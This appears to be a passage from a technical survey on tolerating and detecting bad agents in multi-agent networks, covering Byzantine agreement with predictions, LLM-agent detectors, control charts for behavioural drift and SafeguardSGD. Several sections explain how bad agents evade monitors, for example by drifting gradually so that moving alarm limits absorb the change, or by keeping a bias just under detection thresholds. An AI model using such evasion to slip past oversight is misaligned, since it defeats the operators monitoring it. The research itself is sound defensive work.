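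These figures are averages, and a detector's errors can occur together, just as agents' failures can. If a detector fails completely in one attack out of twenty and catches every bad agent in the rest, it also misses 5% of bad agents on average, but all 40 stay in the network in the attack where it fails.

The calculation assumes that the honest agents all exclude the same agents, and that the error rates hold against an adversary who knows about the detector and adapts to it. The first condition is hard to meet because, if each agent has its own list of suspects, settling on a common list is itself a problem of exact agreement, with the same limit as before.

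### Adding up noisy evidence

An averaging agent can ignore a neighbour without consulting anyone, so it doesn't need a common list. *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions* (Aydın, Akgün and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that judge their neighbours by evidence other than the values those neighbours send. For example, a robot that lies about its location can't easily change the direction from which its radio signal arrives.

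Each message from neighbour j gives agent i a trust score $\alpha_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. A single score is unreliable, so the agent adds them up:

$$\beta_{ij}(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{t}\left(\alpha_{ij}(k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

In the simplest version, an agent subtracts 1/2 from each of a neighbour's scores and trusts the neighbour if the total is positive. Suppose honest neighbours score 0.6 on average and bad ones 0.4. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. By this inequality, the chance of misjudging a neighbour after $T$ observations is at most $e^{-0.02T}$. This bound is about 14% after 100 observations and 0.005% after 500.

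This bound covers one agent's judgement of one neighbour. If 60 honest agents each judge 99 others, they make 5,940 judgements. After 500 observations, the bound on the probability of at least one mistake is still 27%. After 1,000 observations, it is about 0.001%.

Aydın and colleagues credit Yemini, Nedić, Goldsmith and Gil with showing that agents can reach agreement in this way even when most of them are bad. The mistakes eventually stop, and from then on each honest agent averages only with honest neighbours, however many bad ones there are. This requires honest agents to score higher on average than bad ones, and each neighbour's scores to be independent over time. The honest agents must also form a connected network without the bad ones.

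The guarantee is weaker than W-MSR's in one respect, because bad agents can pull the others outside the honest range before the detection mistakes stop. Aydın and colleagues limit the damage by assuming that all values lie within known bounds and by letting agents collect evidence for a while before they start averaging.

A fixed threshold fails when a bad agent misbehaves only some of the time. If it scores 0.4 in one message out of five and 0.6 in the rest, its average is 0.56. Its total therefore keeps growing, and more evidence makes the agent judging it more certain of the wrong conclusion.

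Aydın and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a comparison. Each agent finds the neighbour with the highest total and keeps every neighbour whose total is within $\xi(t+1)^{\gamma}$ of it, where ξ is positive and γ lies between ½ and 1. The totals of two honest neighbours drift apart by chance roughly in proportion to √t, while a bad neighbour's total falls behind in proportion to t. Because the margin grows faster than √t but slower than t, each agent eventually keeps all its honest neighbours and drops all the bad ones.

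"Eventually" can mean a long time. The paper's printed bound on the probability of keeping a bad neighbour is too small, because it adds the margin to the expected gap where the proof subtracts it. The corrected bound still falls exponentially. The bound on the probability of dropping an honest neighbour falls more slowly. With the settings in the paper's simulation, it stays above 1% until the agents have more than three million observations.

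The method worked much sooner in a simulation with 10 honest agents and 15 bad ones. The agents started averaging after about 60 observations, and the honest ones reached agreement in every trial. In the harder setting, the bad agents gave themselves away in only 20% of their messages. All 15 then had average scores of at least 0.52, so with a fixed threshold of 0.5 the honest agents would in the long run have trusted them all. The bad agents also stayed undetected for longer, which moved the outcome further from the value the honest agents would have reached alone. When the bad agents gave themselves away in 80% of messages, most of the remaining error came from wrongly dropping honest agents.

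The simulation drew its trust scores from distributions in which honest agents scored higher on average. It therefore tests what agents can do with good evidence, but not whether a real sensor would provide such evidence when an attacker tries to fool it.

### When the detector may be completely wrong

*Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (Ben-David, Dzulfikar and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumption about the detector's accuracy. Each agent receives a list that marks every agent as honest or bad, and the lists may differ. B is the total number of wrong entries in the honest agents' lists. The procedure must reach exact agreement even if every entry is wrong.

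Good lists save time. If b agents are actually bad, the procedure needs a number of rounds of the order of

$$\min\left(\frac{B}{n}+1,\; b\right)$$

and no procedure can improve on that order. Without signatures, their procedure achieves it only while B is at most of the order of $n^{3/2}$. Beyond that, it takes about as many rounds as a procedure without lists.

The agents first vote on whom to trust, with each honest agent voting from its own list, and each agent classifies another as honest if more than half of the votes say so. With 100 agents, 33 of them bad, a bad agent needs 51 votes to pass as honest. At most 33 of these can come from bad agents, so at least 18 honest agents must have a wrong entry for it. An honest agent fails the vote only if at least 17 honest agents have a wrong entry for it. If the honest agents' lists contain B wrong entries in total, at most B/17 agents can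 therefore be misclassified. If 5% of the entries in the 67 honest agents' lists are wrong, B is 335 and at most 19 agents can be misclassified, which would happen only if the errors were concentrated on those agents.

The honest agents then let small groups of trusted agents lead each phase. They don't know how many misclassifications there are, so they allow for one, then two, then four, and so on. Alongside each attempt they run an ordinary procedure that finishes early when few agents are bad, so useless lists slow them down by only a constant factor.

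The lists don't raise the share of bad agents the network can tolerate, which stays below a third, or just below a half with signatures. If the lists may be worthless, agents with lists are in the same position as agents without them, so the usual impossibility proof still applies.

Accurate lists don't save messages either. Ben-David and colleagues prove that even when every entry is correct, the honest agents must send at least on the order of n + f² messages. If an honest agent exchanged messages with only a few others and they were all bad, they would control everything it heard. It has to guard against this even when its list is correct, because it can't know that the list is correct.

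The original procedure sent far more data than this because every agent sent its whole list to every other agent. With 1,000 agents, that comes to a billion bits. In *Predictions Can Only Help! Communication Efficient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions*, Dufay and Dzulfikar (2026) avoid this by dividing the agents into groups that each elect a leader, so agents send only a few names to each group. The amount of data then grows roughly as n² instead of n³. The number of rounds is also within a constant factor of the best possible for any B, with or without signatures.

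### Trading one guarantee for another

A designer who trusts the detector can make the network tolerate more bad agents when the detector is right, in exchange for tolerating fewer when it is wrong. *Resilient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (Dallot, Melnyk and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this tradeoff for the case where all agents receive the same list from the detector. A network of n agents that tolerates αn bad agents when the list is right can tolerate at most (1 − α)n/2 − 1 when it is wrong, or (1 − α)n − 1 if agents sign their messages. For 100 agents, the choices include the following:

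| Bad agents tolerated if the list is right | If it is wrong, without signatures | If it is wrong, with signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 49 |
| 60 | 19 | 39 |
| 80 | 9 | 19 |

Without a list, the network could tolerate 33 bad agents, or 49 with signatures.

To reach the middle row without signatures, the agents choose a committee of at least 59, which is large enough to tolerate 19 bad members. They start with everyone the list marks as honest and, if that is too few, add others in a fixed order. The committee runs an ordinary procedure and tells the rest what it decided. If the list is right and 60 agents are bad, the committee consists of the 40 honest agents and 19 bad ones. If the list is worthless but only 19 agents are bad, the committee has at most 19 bad members.

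The designer can't have more because no three fail-prone sets may cover the network. The network must survive if all 60 flagged agents are bad. If it also had to survive any 20 bad agents, the 60 flagged agents and two groups of 20 from the other 40 would be three fail-prone sets that cover all 100.

A few wrong entries do little harm. In the middle row, each one lowers the number of bad agents the network can tolerate by at most one, up to about 40 wrong entries. The detector at the start of this section made five mistakes, so this network could tolerate 55 bad agents, which is more than 40. With up to 26 mistakes, it would still tolerate more bad agents than a network without a list.

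The agents can't fall back on an ordinary procedure if the list is wrong, because they can't tell that the first procedure has failed. Ben-David and colleagues could combine the two because a wrong list only slowed their procedure down.

All this assumes that the agents share one list. If each agent has its own, Dallot and colleagues prove that a network designed to tolerate half or more of its agents being bad has no guarantee when the lists are wrong. Suppose there are ten honest agents, five starting with 0 and five with 1, and each group's lists mark the other group as bad. Because the network is designed to tolerate half its agents being bad, each group must be able to decide without the other, so the first decides on 0 and the second on 1. It is an open question whether separate lists can help a network designed to tolerate between a third and a half of its agents being bad.

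Ben-David (2026), in *Decoupling Faults from Uncertainty*, shows what becomes possible if separate lists are never badly wrong. If each honest agent's list has at most k wrong entries, agreement is possible whenever

$$n \ge f + 4k + 1$$

With 100 agents and k = 5, the network can tolerate 79 bad ones. But k has to cover the list with the most mistakes, and a detector with a 5% error rate makes five mistakes per list on average, so some lists can have more. If the mistakes are independent, setting k = 14 still lets the network tolerate 43 bad agents, and the chance that any of 60 honest agents' lists has more than 14 mistakes is below 1%.

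The promise also reduces the number of messages. When k is small compared with √n, the honest agents send far fewer than n² messages, even if a large fixed share of the network is bad. Each honest agent needs to hear only from agents near the top of its own list, because at most k of the entries can be wrong. If all honest agents have the same list with at most five errors, the first 16 agents on it can decide for everyone.

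Ben-David acknowledges that practical detectors generally can't guarantee such a bound against an adversary that behaves honestly until a critical round.

These results make different assumptions about the detector, so some allow a majority of bad agents and others keep the one-third limit. The table compares them for 100 agents without signatures.

| Result | Assumption about the detector | Bad agents tolerated | If the assumption fails |
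|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | None | 33 | Not applicable |
| Dallot and colleagues, with α = 0.6 | The shared list is right | 60 | 19 |
| Ben-David, with k = 5 | At most five errors in each list | 79 | No guarantee |
| Aydın and colleagues | Honest agents score higher on average | Any number, if the honest agents stay connected | No guarantee |

The last row also concerns an easier task, approximate agreement.

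### How well do real detectors work?

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, built a detector for language-model agents that debate a question. They trained a small model on more than 100,000 pairs of good and bad answers to score the good ones higher. In each round of a debate, each protected agent uses this model to score everyone's messages, then permanently ignores the k agents with the lowest scores.

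They tested it on groups of five honest agents and three adversarial ones, using six sets of questions and six kinds of attack, three of which were absent from the training data. In their abstract, they report that detection is close to 100% within two rounds. But on the individual question sets, the detector classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly, wrongly flagging 8% to 13% of honest agents and missing 9% to 14% of adversarial ones.

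Even the lower figures would matter for exact agreement. Eight agents can tolerate only two bad ones, but if the detector misses each of the three adversaries independently with 14% probability, at most one remains in about 95% of debates. A group needs only four agents to tolerate one adversary.

The tests used a different task, in which the group chose its answer by majority vote. Five honest agents can outvote three adversaries unless the debate changes their minds, so the detector had to stop the adversaries from persuading them. Under the three strongest attacks, the group's accuracy was between 83% and 88% by the third round, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack. Under the three weaker attacks, it recovered to between 90% and 94%.

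The detector learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, so an honest agent that makes one bad mistake may be removed for the rest of the debate. The rule also needs a suitable k. With k = 1, it removes three agents over three rounds, which happens to be the number of adversaries in the tests. In a group with no adversaries, it would remove three honest agents.

If all the protected agents run the same model on the same messages, they will ignore the same agents, which satisfies the first condition. But a message that fools one of them will also fool the rest. Feng and Pan argue that imitation, gradual manipulation and collusion would not defeat the detector, but they don't report a test in which an attacker tunes its messages against the detector's scores.

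In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) looked for bad agents among simulated traffic lights that had learned to coordinate by exchanging messages. The bad agents kept showing the same phase, received inverted or noisy traffic data, or worked together to favour one phase. After a run, the detector summarises how each agent moved between situations and actions, and how its use of communication links differed from expected use. The Isolation Forest algorithm then ranks the agents by how easy they are to separate from the rest.

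Murimi scores the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen bad agent ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A random ranking would score 0.5. With 10% of agents bad, the detector scored 0.982 against two of the attacks in a network of 100 agents, and 0.843 against inverted traffic data in a network of 25.

A score of 0.982 means that on average fewer than two of the 90 honest agents look more suspicious than a given bad one. In a network of 25 with two or three bad agents, a score of 0.843 means that about three or four honest agents look more suspicious than a typical bad one, so excluding the top two or three would often remove honest ones. The best kind of evidence also varied with the attack, and a designer doesn't know in advance which attack to expect. In the smaller network, behaviour alone scored 0.917 against coordinated agents.

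In the tests, the detector used the true share of bad agents to set how many it flagged. The ranking scores don't depend on this, but in a real network the cut-off would have to be chosen without knowing the share. The share also never exceeded 30%, so the tests don't show whether such a detector could keep a network working beyond the one-third limit. There is reason to doubt it, because a method that looks for unusual agents works best when bad agents are rare. If most of the traffic lights had the same fault, the ones without it would look unusual.

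Of the methods with test results here, only the trust scores of Aydın and colleagues don't need an estimate of the number of bad agents. They compare each neighbour with the most trusted one, so at least one neighbour must be honest.

None of these tests shows how error rates change when an adversary studies the detector. Testing agents on questions with known answers could limit what the adversary gains from this, provided agents can't tell those questions from real ones. Suppose honest agents answer 5% of questions wrongly and bad ones 20%. Excluding every agent that gets 12 or more of 100 test questions wrong would catch about 99% of the bad agents and wrongly exclude about 0.4% of the honest ones. A bad agent could pass nine times in ten by cutting its error rate to 8%, but it would then do little more damage than an honest agent, unless it saved its wrong answers for the questions that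 mattered most.

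## Does monitoring drift expose bad agents?

The detectors in the previous section judge whether an agent's behaviour looks bad. Another approach is to look for drift, because an operator who can't tell whether an agent's answers are right may still notice that they have changed. The operator has to measure the change against something, and there are three common yardsticks:

- a fixed past, such as the agent's behaviour in its first month;
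- a moving past, such as its behaviour over the last week;
- its peers, meaning what the other agents are doing at the same time.

Suppose five thermometers in a greenhouse correctly read 20 degrees in spring and 30 in summer. All five look faulty if we compare them with their spring readings, but not if we compare them with last week's readings or with each other. Now suppose the sensor in one of them is ageing, so that it reads 0.01 degrees higher every day. Nobody would notice the 0.07 degrees this adds over a week, but after a year the thermometer reads 3.65 degrees higher than the other four.

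### How a control chart works

Factories use control charts to notice when a machine has gone out of adjustment. As NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute, explains, the chart plots a measurement over time around a centre line at its usual mean, with a limit on either side. If past measurements have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the limits are

$$\mu - k\sigma \quad\text{and}\quad \mu + k\sigma$$

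A point outside the limits triggers an alarm, and someone then looks for the cause. Usually k is set to 3. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about one point in 370 then falls outside the limits by chance alone. With k = 2 it is about one in 22, and with k = 5 about one in 1.7 million.

Wide limits make small changes hard to see. If the mean shifts by one standard deviation, a chart with k = 3 raises an alarm only about once in 44 points. ASTM, a standards organisation, says these charts quickly detect shifts of more than 1.5 standard deviations but are insensitive to smaller ones. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects smaller shifts because it adds up deviations over successive points. Operators can also look for patterns inside the limits, such as a long run of points on one side of the centre line, but ASTM warns that using several such rules causes more false alarms.

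### From written answers to one curve

A language-model agent produces text, so there is no obvious number to plot. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, derive one from the agents' answers to a fixed set of M questions. They build on a way of mapping agents developed by Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*. The method has five steps:

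1. At each time, every agent answers the same questions. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, so that similar answers get nearby vectors.
2. Software calculates the distance between every pair of agents, including between an agent now and the same or another agent earlier.
3. A technique called multidimensional scaling turns these distances into a map. Each agent has one point on the map for each time, and agents with similar answers are close together.
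4. The software then compares the whole cloud of points at one time with the cloud at every other time. A second round of scaling turns these comparisons into a single number for each time, which gives one curve for the whole network.
5. A control chart monitors the curve.

The distance in step 2 between agent n at time t and agent n′ at time t′ is

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\left\lVert \bar X_n^{(t)} - \bar X_{n'}^{(t')} \right\rVert_F$$

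where $\bar X_n^{(t)}$ is a table with one row for each question, holding the vector of the agent's answer (or the average vector, if it answered several times). The norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared differences between the two tables.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. It also doesn't need access to an agent's internals, so it works on models that their owners keep secret. But it can only detect changes in how agents answer the chosen questions.

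### Five agents that learn from each other

Helm and colleagues tested the chart on five agents running gpt-4o-mini, with 50 questions. Forty questions had fixed answers, and each of the other ten answers had a 4% chance of changing at every step. Each agent started with the answers to ten questions, eight fixed and two changing, with no overlap between agents. An agent received updates only for its own two changing answers, so it had to learn the others by asking. At each step, every agent asked another randomly chosen agent five questions.

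These agents needed to drift to do well. When they kept the first answer they stored, the network's curve soon went flat, and their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, which is no better than chance. When they stored new answers and preferred recent ones, they were much more accurate, and the curve kept moving.

Helm and colleagues then charted the learning agents, first using fixed limits calculated from steps 100 to 300. The curve drifted steadily below its earlier mean and set off repeated alarms, all false because every agent was honest. They then recalculated the limits at every step from the previous 200 steps. These limits followed the curve, and most points stayed inside them.

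Next, they made one of the five agents bad. After behaving normally for a while, it began answering other agents' questions with a fixed, meaningless phrase. When the agent changed quickly, the curve jumped past the moving limits and set off several alarms in a row, with both k = 2 and k = 3. When it changed gradually, the limits rose along with the curve, and most points stayed inside them. The honest agents' accuracy partly recovered after the quick change but settled at a lower level after the gradual one.

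To find out how often this happens, they ran 100 repetitions each with no bad agent, a quick one and a gradual one. Calling a language model that many times would have cost too much, so they replaced it with a simple rule. An honest agent gave the most relevant answer it had stored, or said it didn't know. If it came across the bad phrase, it repeated it 80% of the time, about as often as the real model had. Gradual misbehaviour raised fewer alarms than quick misbehaviour at k = 2, 3 and 5. At k = 5, where the limits are widest and an alarm requires the most evidence, gradual misbehaviour was nearly indistinguishable from no misbehaviour. That result is less striking than it sounds, because limits that wide would miss many other changes too.

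The same simulation without a language model also covered networks of up to 100,000 agents. In one network of 100,000, 100 bad agents (0.1%) misbehaved gradually. By the end, 57% of the honest agents had the phrase in memory, though they didn't necessarily repeat it in every answer. The chart raised fewer alarms than in matching runs without bad agents.

Gradual misbehaviour sometimes raised the number of alarms. With 50 questions instead of the 500 used in that network, a single bad agent got its phrase into every honest agent's memory, but networks of 1,000 or more agents then raised 1.4 to 1.8 times as many alarms as usual. An operator would find this increase hard to use, because more than half of those alarms would have occurred anyway.

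In all these tests, the software drew the map and the curve after the run ended, using data from the whole run. A live monitor would have to draw the map from an early reference period and then keep it fixed. As Helm and colleagues point out, an agent that was already bad during that period would help define what counts as normal.

### Why moving limits miss gradual change

Gradual change goes undetected because the chart's limits move with it. Suppose the curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the chart sets its limits using k = 3 and the previous 200 steps. The mean then jumps to 4 and stays there. The table shows roughly how the limits change.

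| Steps since the jump | Mean of the window | Standard deviation | Upper limit | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 14% |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0.3% |

Each step adds a new value near 4 to the window. This raises the mean, and also the standard deviation, because the window now mixes values near 0 with values near 4. The alarms have almost stopped after 50 steps. After 200 steps all the old values have left the window, and the chart behaves exactly as it did before the jump. An operator might mistake the lack of alarms for a recovery. Fixed limits would have kept raising an alarm at 84% of steps.

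Helm and colleagues prove that, in general, if a lasting shift changes only the mean, the chance of an alarm returns to its earlier level after one full window. A sudden shift causes a burst of alarms before then, but a gradual one may not, because the baseline absorbs each small change. In effect, moving limits test how fast a network changes, whatever the reason. Honest agents that all hear surprising news at once could set off an alarm, while slow corruption might not.

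A cumulative-sum chart has the same problem. If its reference value comes from recent data, that value also absorbs the shift. If the value is fixed, the chart adds up the changes caused by honest learning and raises false alarms. Helm and colleagues suggest running both kinds of chart on the same curve, since one may detect behaviour that the other misses.

### A trade-off between learning and security

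A monitor should detect drift that an adversary causes without raising extra alarms when agents learn about real changes. Helm and colleagues prove that moving limits fail to detect this drift, because bad agents can shift the network while keeping the alarm rate as close to normal as they like. Fixed limits can raise extra alarms after a real change, because the change may push the curve outside them permanently.

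(The proof about fixed limits claims too much. It says that if honest learning shifts the mean by more than k standard deviations, the chance of an alarm at each point approaches 1. This overlooks the ordinary variation around the new mean. In the example above the chance is 84%, and for a shift only just larger than k standard deviations it is about a half. False alarms would still be constant, so the conclusion stands.)

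The result about moving limits rests on several assumptions:

- Without misbehaviour, the values on the curve are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.
- Up to some total amount of misbehaviour, the expected shift in the curve is proportional to that amount.
- The size of the shift becomes more predictable as the number of bad agents grows.
- Misbehaviour that is rare has only a small effect on the curve at each step.

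The theorem applies only to shifts below a certain size, and it requires enough bad agents to make the outcome reliable. It shows that an undetected shift is possible, but not that an adversary could easily work out how to cause one.

The first assumption is the least realistic. Helm and colleagues say that it doesn't hold in practice or in their own simulation. They also say that the results extend to some processes whose values depend on earlier ones, but they don't give a proof. Under this assumption the network never drifts, so fixed limits would work well and moving ones would be unnecessary. The evidence for networks that do drift comes from the simulations.

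Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can meet both goals against every adversary. This is unproven and may depend on what the monitor knows. In their experiment, 40 of the 50 questions had answers that never changed. Once an honest agent has learned one of these answers, it has no good reason to change it. An operator who knew which questions these were could therefore compare an agent's answers to them with its answers from a fixed earlier time, without penalising later learning. A bad agent that could tell which questions change could evade this check by misbehaving only on those. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to remain even for monitors that can read an agent's reasoning or memory, but they call this an open question.

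### Comparing agents with their peers

In joint training, honest workers' gradients change together as the shared model improves, so the differences between workers don't reflect this shared change.

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use these differences in a method called SafeguardSGD. The server keeps a running sum of the gradients from each worker. In every round it does the following:

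1. It finds a worker whose sum is close to the sums of more than half of all the workers, and uses that sum as a reference.
2. It removes any worker whose sum is too far from the reference.
3. It updates the model using the plain mean of the remaining workers' latest gradients.

Over T rounds, an honest worker's random errors typically add up to about √T standard deviations, while the total error from a steady bias grows in proportion to T. The table shows this for a bias of 0.1 standard deviations per round.

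| Rounds | Typical sum of honest noise | Sum of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

The worker's accumulated bias is as large as typical honest noise after 100 rounds and ten times as large after 10,000. The server can't remove every worker whose sum reaches the typical noise level, because honest workers often exceed it by chance. If it waits until a worker's sum is five times that level, it will catch this worker after about 2,500 rounds.

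A bad worker can avoid removal by keeping its sum below the threshold. But the threshold grows only about as fast as √T, so the worker's average bias per round has to shrink over time. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that bad workers that stay under the threshold can't slow training much.

In a test of SafeguardSGD, ten workers, four of them bad, trained an image classifier. Using only the honest workers' gradients gave an accuracy of 91.7%. Under one strong attack, which hid a consistent bias within the noise of the honest gradients, SafeguardSGD still reached 91.8%, while the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all ended at 21% to 22%. Krum isn't designed for four bad workers out of ten, but it did hardly better with three. These three earlier rules evaluate each round separately, so they can't detect the bias building up over many rounds.

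SafeguardSGD kept accuracy high even when it detected no bad workers. It detected none of the workers that trained on wrong labels or sent out-of-date gradients, yet accuracy stayed above 91%. It also detected none in a test with an attack designed to stay under its thresholds, where accuracy fell only to 89.3%.

The method requires more than half of the workers to be honest, because otherwise the reference could come from a bad one. Workers must also keep the same identity, because one that returned under a new name would have a clean record. The server can handle some changes of identity, and workers that recover from a temporary fault, by periodically readmitting everyone and restarting the sums. It also needs suitable thresholds, which in the experiments came from a trial run on a worker known to be honest.

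The most restrictive requirement is that every honest worker's gradient must equal the same true gradient on average. An honest worker with unusual data also has a steady bias, so the server will eventually remove that worker. To keep a worker that differs by 0.1 standard deviations per round, the server would have to raise the threshold in proportion to T, and a bad worker could then hide a bias of the same size indefinitely. A longer record therefore doesn't remove the error that heterogeneity causes in joint training.

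Peer comparison is also harder when agents learn from each other's answers than in joint training, where a worker can influence another worker's gradient only through the shared model. In the experiment by Helm and colleagues, honest agents stored and repeated the bad agent's phrase, so they became more like the bad agent and it stood out less.

The three yardsticks respond differently to gradual change. The table assumes that the change eventually becomes large and that a single bad agent doesn't cause its peers to drift with it.

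| What gradually happens | Fixed past | Moving past | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the agents learn something new | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| One agent turns bad | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| All the agents turn bad in the same way | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

Comparing each agent with both its peers and a fixed record of its own past behavior can therefore identify one agent that has changed differently from the rest. But no combination of the three comparisons can distinguish shared learning from shared failure, and shared failure is a real possibility when all the agents run the same model. An operator needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as the agents' results on questions with known answers.

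### Finding the agent that changed

SafeguardSGD keeps a separate record for each worker, so it identifies the workers it removes. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that an alarm on the chart of the whole network shows that the network has shifted, but not which agent caused the shift. They suggest charting each agent separately, but warn that the trade-off between learning and security would still apply and that the false alarms would add up.

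The table illustrates the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and catching sudden jumps, assuming the measurements follow a normal distribution. The third column shows how wide the limits must be for all the charts together to raise only about one false alarm in 370 steps. The last column shows the probability that a chart with those limits immediately catches a sudden jump of three standard deviations.

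| Agents charted | False alarms with k = 3 | k needed | Chance of catching the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in 370 steps | 3.0 | 50% |
| 5 | One in 74 steps | 3.5 | 32% |
| 100 | One in 4 steps | 4.2 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 270 at every step | 5.6 | 0.5% |

An alarm that correctly detects a change might still point to the wrong agent. An honest agent that has picked up a bad agent's answers has also changed, so its chart could raise an alarm, perhaps before the bad agent's does.

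Bridgeford and Helm offer a test for whether an agent has changed between two dates. The agent answers each question several times on both dates, and the test measures how far its point on the map has moved. The test then randomly shuffles the answers between the two dates many times, measuring the distance after each shuffle. If the real distance is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the movement is unlikely to be due to chance.

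The test should wrongly flag an unchanged agent 5% of the time, but in simulations the rate was between 5% and 10%. With 99 agents, that means about five to ten false flags each time the operator compares two dates. A variant brings the rate close to 5% but misses more real changes. Bridgeford and Helm also have a test for whole groups of agents, which takes far fewer resources to run and keeps false flags close to the intended rate. Like the network-wide chart, it doesn't show which agent changed.

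Both tests were tried on 99 simulated members of the US Congress. Each was a small language model that answered questions using one politician's tweets up to a given date. The agents answered 100 questions on each of three topics at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024. Their answers changed on all three topics. On public health, the largest changes clustered around the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. The clustering was weaker on general politics and could have been chance, and there was none on sweets and chocolate.

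The questions about sweets served as a control, because a general change in writing style or software would have affected those answers too. An operator could similarly compare topics to narrow down where an agent's answers have changed. But the changes on public health were not misbehaviour, since the agents were following what real politicians had written. Bridgeford and Helm stress that their tests can't determine whether a change came from an agent's model, tools, data or surroundings.

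One proposal for agents with memory is to measure their normal rate of change first and then look for departures from it. This would keep ordinary learning from setting off the test, but the test would also miss harmful changes that are no faster than ordinary learning.

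## Can bad agents be isolated without being identified?

An alarm on a network-wide chart can show that something has gone wrong without showing which agent to cut off. The thermometers in the first section had the same problem. A and B could have solved it by ignoring both suspects, but they would have ignored an honest agent too. Larger networks have several ways to isolate bad agents without identifying them, and these differ in how they harm the honest agents.

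### Noticing is easier than naming

In *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010) work out how much easier it is to detect bad agents than to identify them in a network where agents average their neighbours' values. Each agent knows the whole network and all the weights, but receives values only from its neighbours. It looks for values that the averaging rule could not have produced. Every agent sends the same value to all its neighbours, so bad agents can't equivocate.

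Suppose four agents, O, L, Z and R, sit in a circle in that order. In each round, each agent moves to the mean of its own value and its two neighbours' values. O hears L and R but not Z. O, L and R all start at 12, and after one round L is at 12 and R is at 14. O can work out that L's move is right only if Z started at 12, and R's only if Z started at 18. Since Z sent both of them the same number, L or R must be bad.

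O can't tell whether L or R is lying. If Z started at 18, L is lying, and if Z started at 12, R is lying. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the liar can keep calculating its values as if Z had started at the other number. If L and R are both bad, they can act as if Z had started at 12 when it started at 18. O then receives exactly what an honest network would have sent, so it doesn't know that anything is wrong.

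The same reasoning applies to any network with connectivity k, where k agents form a cut between the observer and some of the others. If all k are bad, they can invent everything the observer learns about the agents on the far side. If even one is honest, its values will normally contradict what the others invent. The bad agents need to make up only half the cut to avoid being identified, because the two halves then imply different starting values for the far side and the observer can't tell which half is honest.

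Pasqualetti and colleagues prove the following:

- Any k − 1 bad agents are detectable, but some sets of k can avoid detection.
- Any ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋ bad agents are identifiable, but some sets with one more agent can avoid identification.

The guarantees in both lines hold "generically", meaning for almost all choices of weights. If they fail for one choice, a tiny random change to the weights restores them.

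| Connectivity | Bad agents that others can always detect | Bad agents that others can always identify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |

Agents that fail by accident are easier to identify, because random errors rarely form a consistent false account. The other agents can generically identify up to k − 1 of them. This is partly true by definition, because Pasqualetti and colleagues call agents faulty only if their behaviour is identifiable, and malicious otherwise. Once k agents may be bad, even accidental failures can become impossible to trace, because whatever k agents behind a cut do, the k agents on the cut could have produced the same messages.

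These results don't cover an agent that lies about its starting value and then follows the rule. If ten agents have equal influence on the outcome, one that adds 30 to its starting value moves the outcome by 3, and nobody can detect the lie unless 30 is implausibly large.

Identification also takes a lot of computation. In the general method, each agent runs a separate set of calculations for every group of f + 1 other agents. With 100 agents and f = 3, that is about 3.8 million groups per agent. Pasqualetti and colleagues offer a method that needs less computation for networks made of weakly linked clusters, but it only identifies agents whose misbehaviour exceeds a threshold.

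### Agreeing or raising an alarm

If identifying an adversary is too difficult, agents can instead detect that one is present. *VALID* (Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that train a model together without a server. The honest agents either accept a model or declare that an adversary is present, without saying which agent it is.

They first train with plain averaging, as if everyone were honest. Then they run three checks:

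1. Each agent must have sent the same messages to all its neighbours, and each new set of parameters must follow from the earlier messages. To save communication, agents compare short numerical summaries of their records. They calculate these with secret keys, which they reveal only after publishing their first summaries, so a bad agent can't prepare a false record that fits.
2. The agents' final gradients must add up to roughly zero, as they do at the best parameters for everyone's data. Their average squared size must also be no more than δ, a limit that the agents know in advance.
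3. Any agent that finds a problem raises an alarm, and its neighbours pass the alarm on.

A bad agent that interferes with the last step may leave only some honest agents with an alarm, but the rest still end up with an acceptable model.

The method requires only that the honest agents stay connected to each other. It sets no limit on the number of bad agents, so eight out of ten could be bad. This is possible because the method doesn't guarantee that training will finish. A single bad agent can force an alarm in every run by deliberately failing a check. The honest agents could then switch to a robust aggregation rule, as Bakshi and colleagues suggest, but the usual limits would apply to that rule. The method helps in runs without an attack, where the agents avoid the errors that robust rules make when honest agents have different data.

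An adversary can also avoid the alarm by pretending to have unusual data. Suppose each agent's error is ½(x − a)², where a depends on its data, so the best x for the whole network is the mean of the a's. Four honest agents have a = 10, and the alarm threshold δ is 4. A bad agent that claims a = 15 moves the model from 10 to 11. The average squared gradient is then 4, which does not exceed δ, so there is no alarm. Claiming 16 would raise it to 5.76 and set off the alarm.

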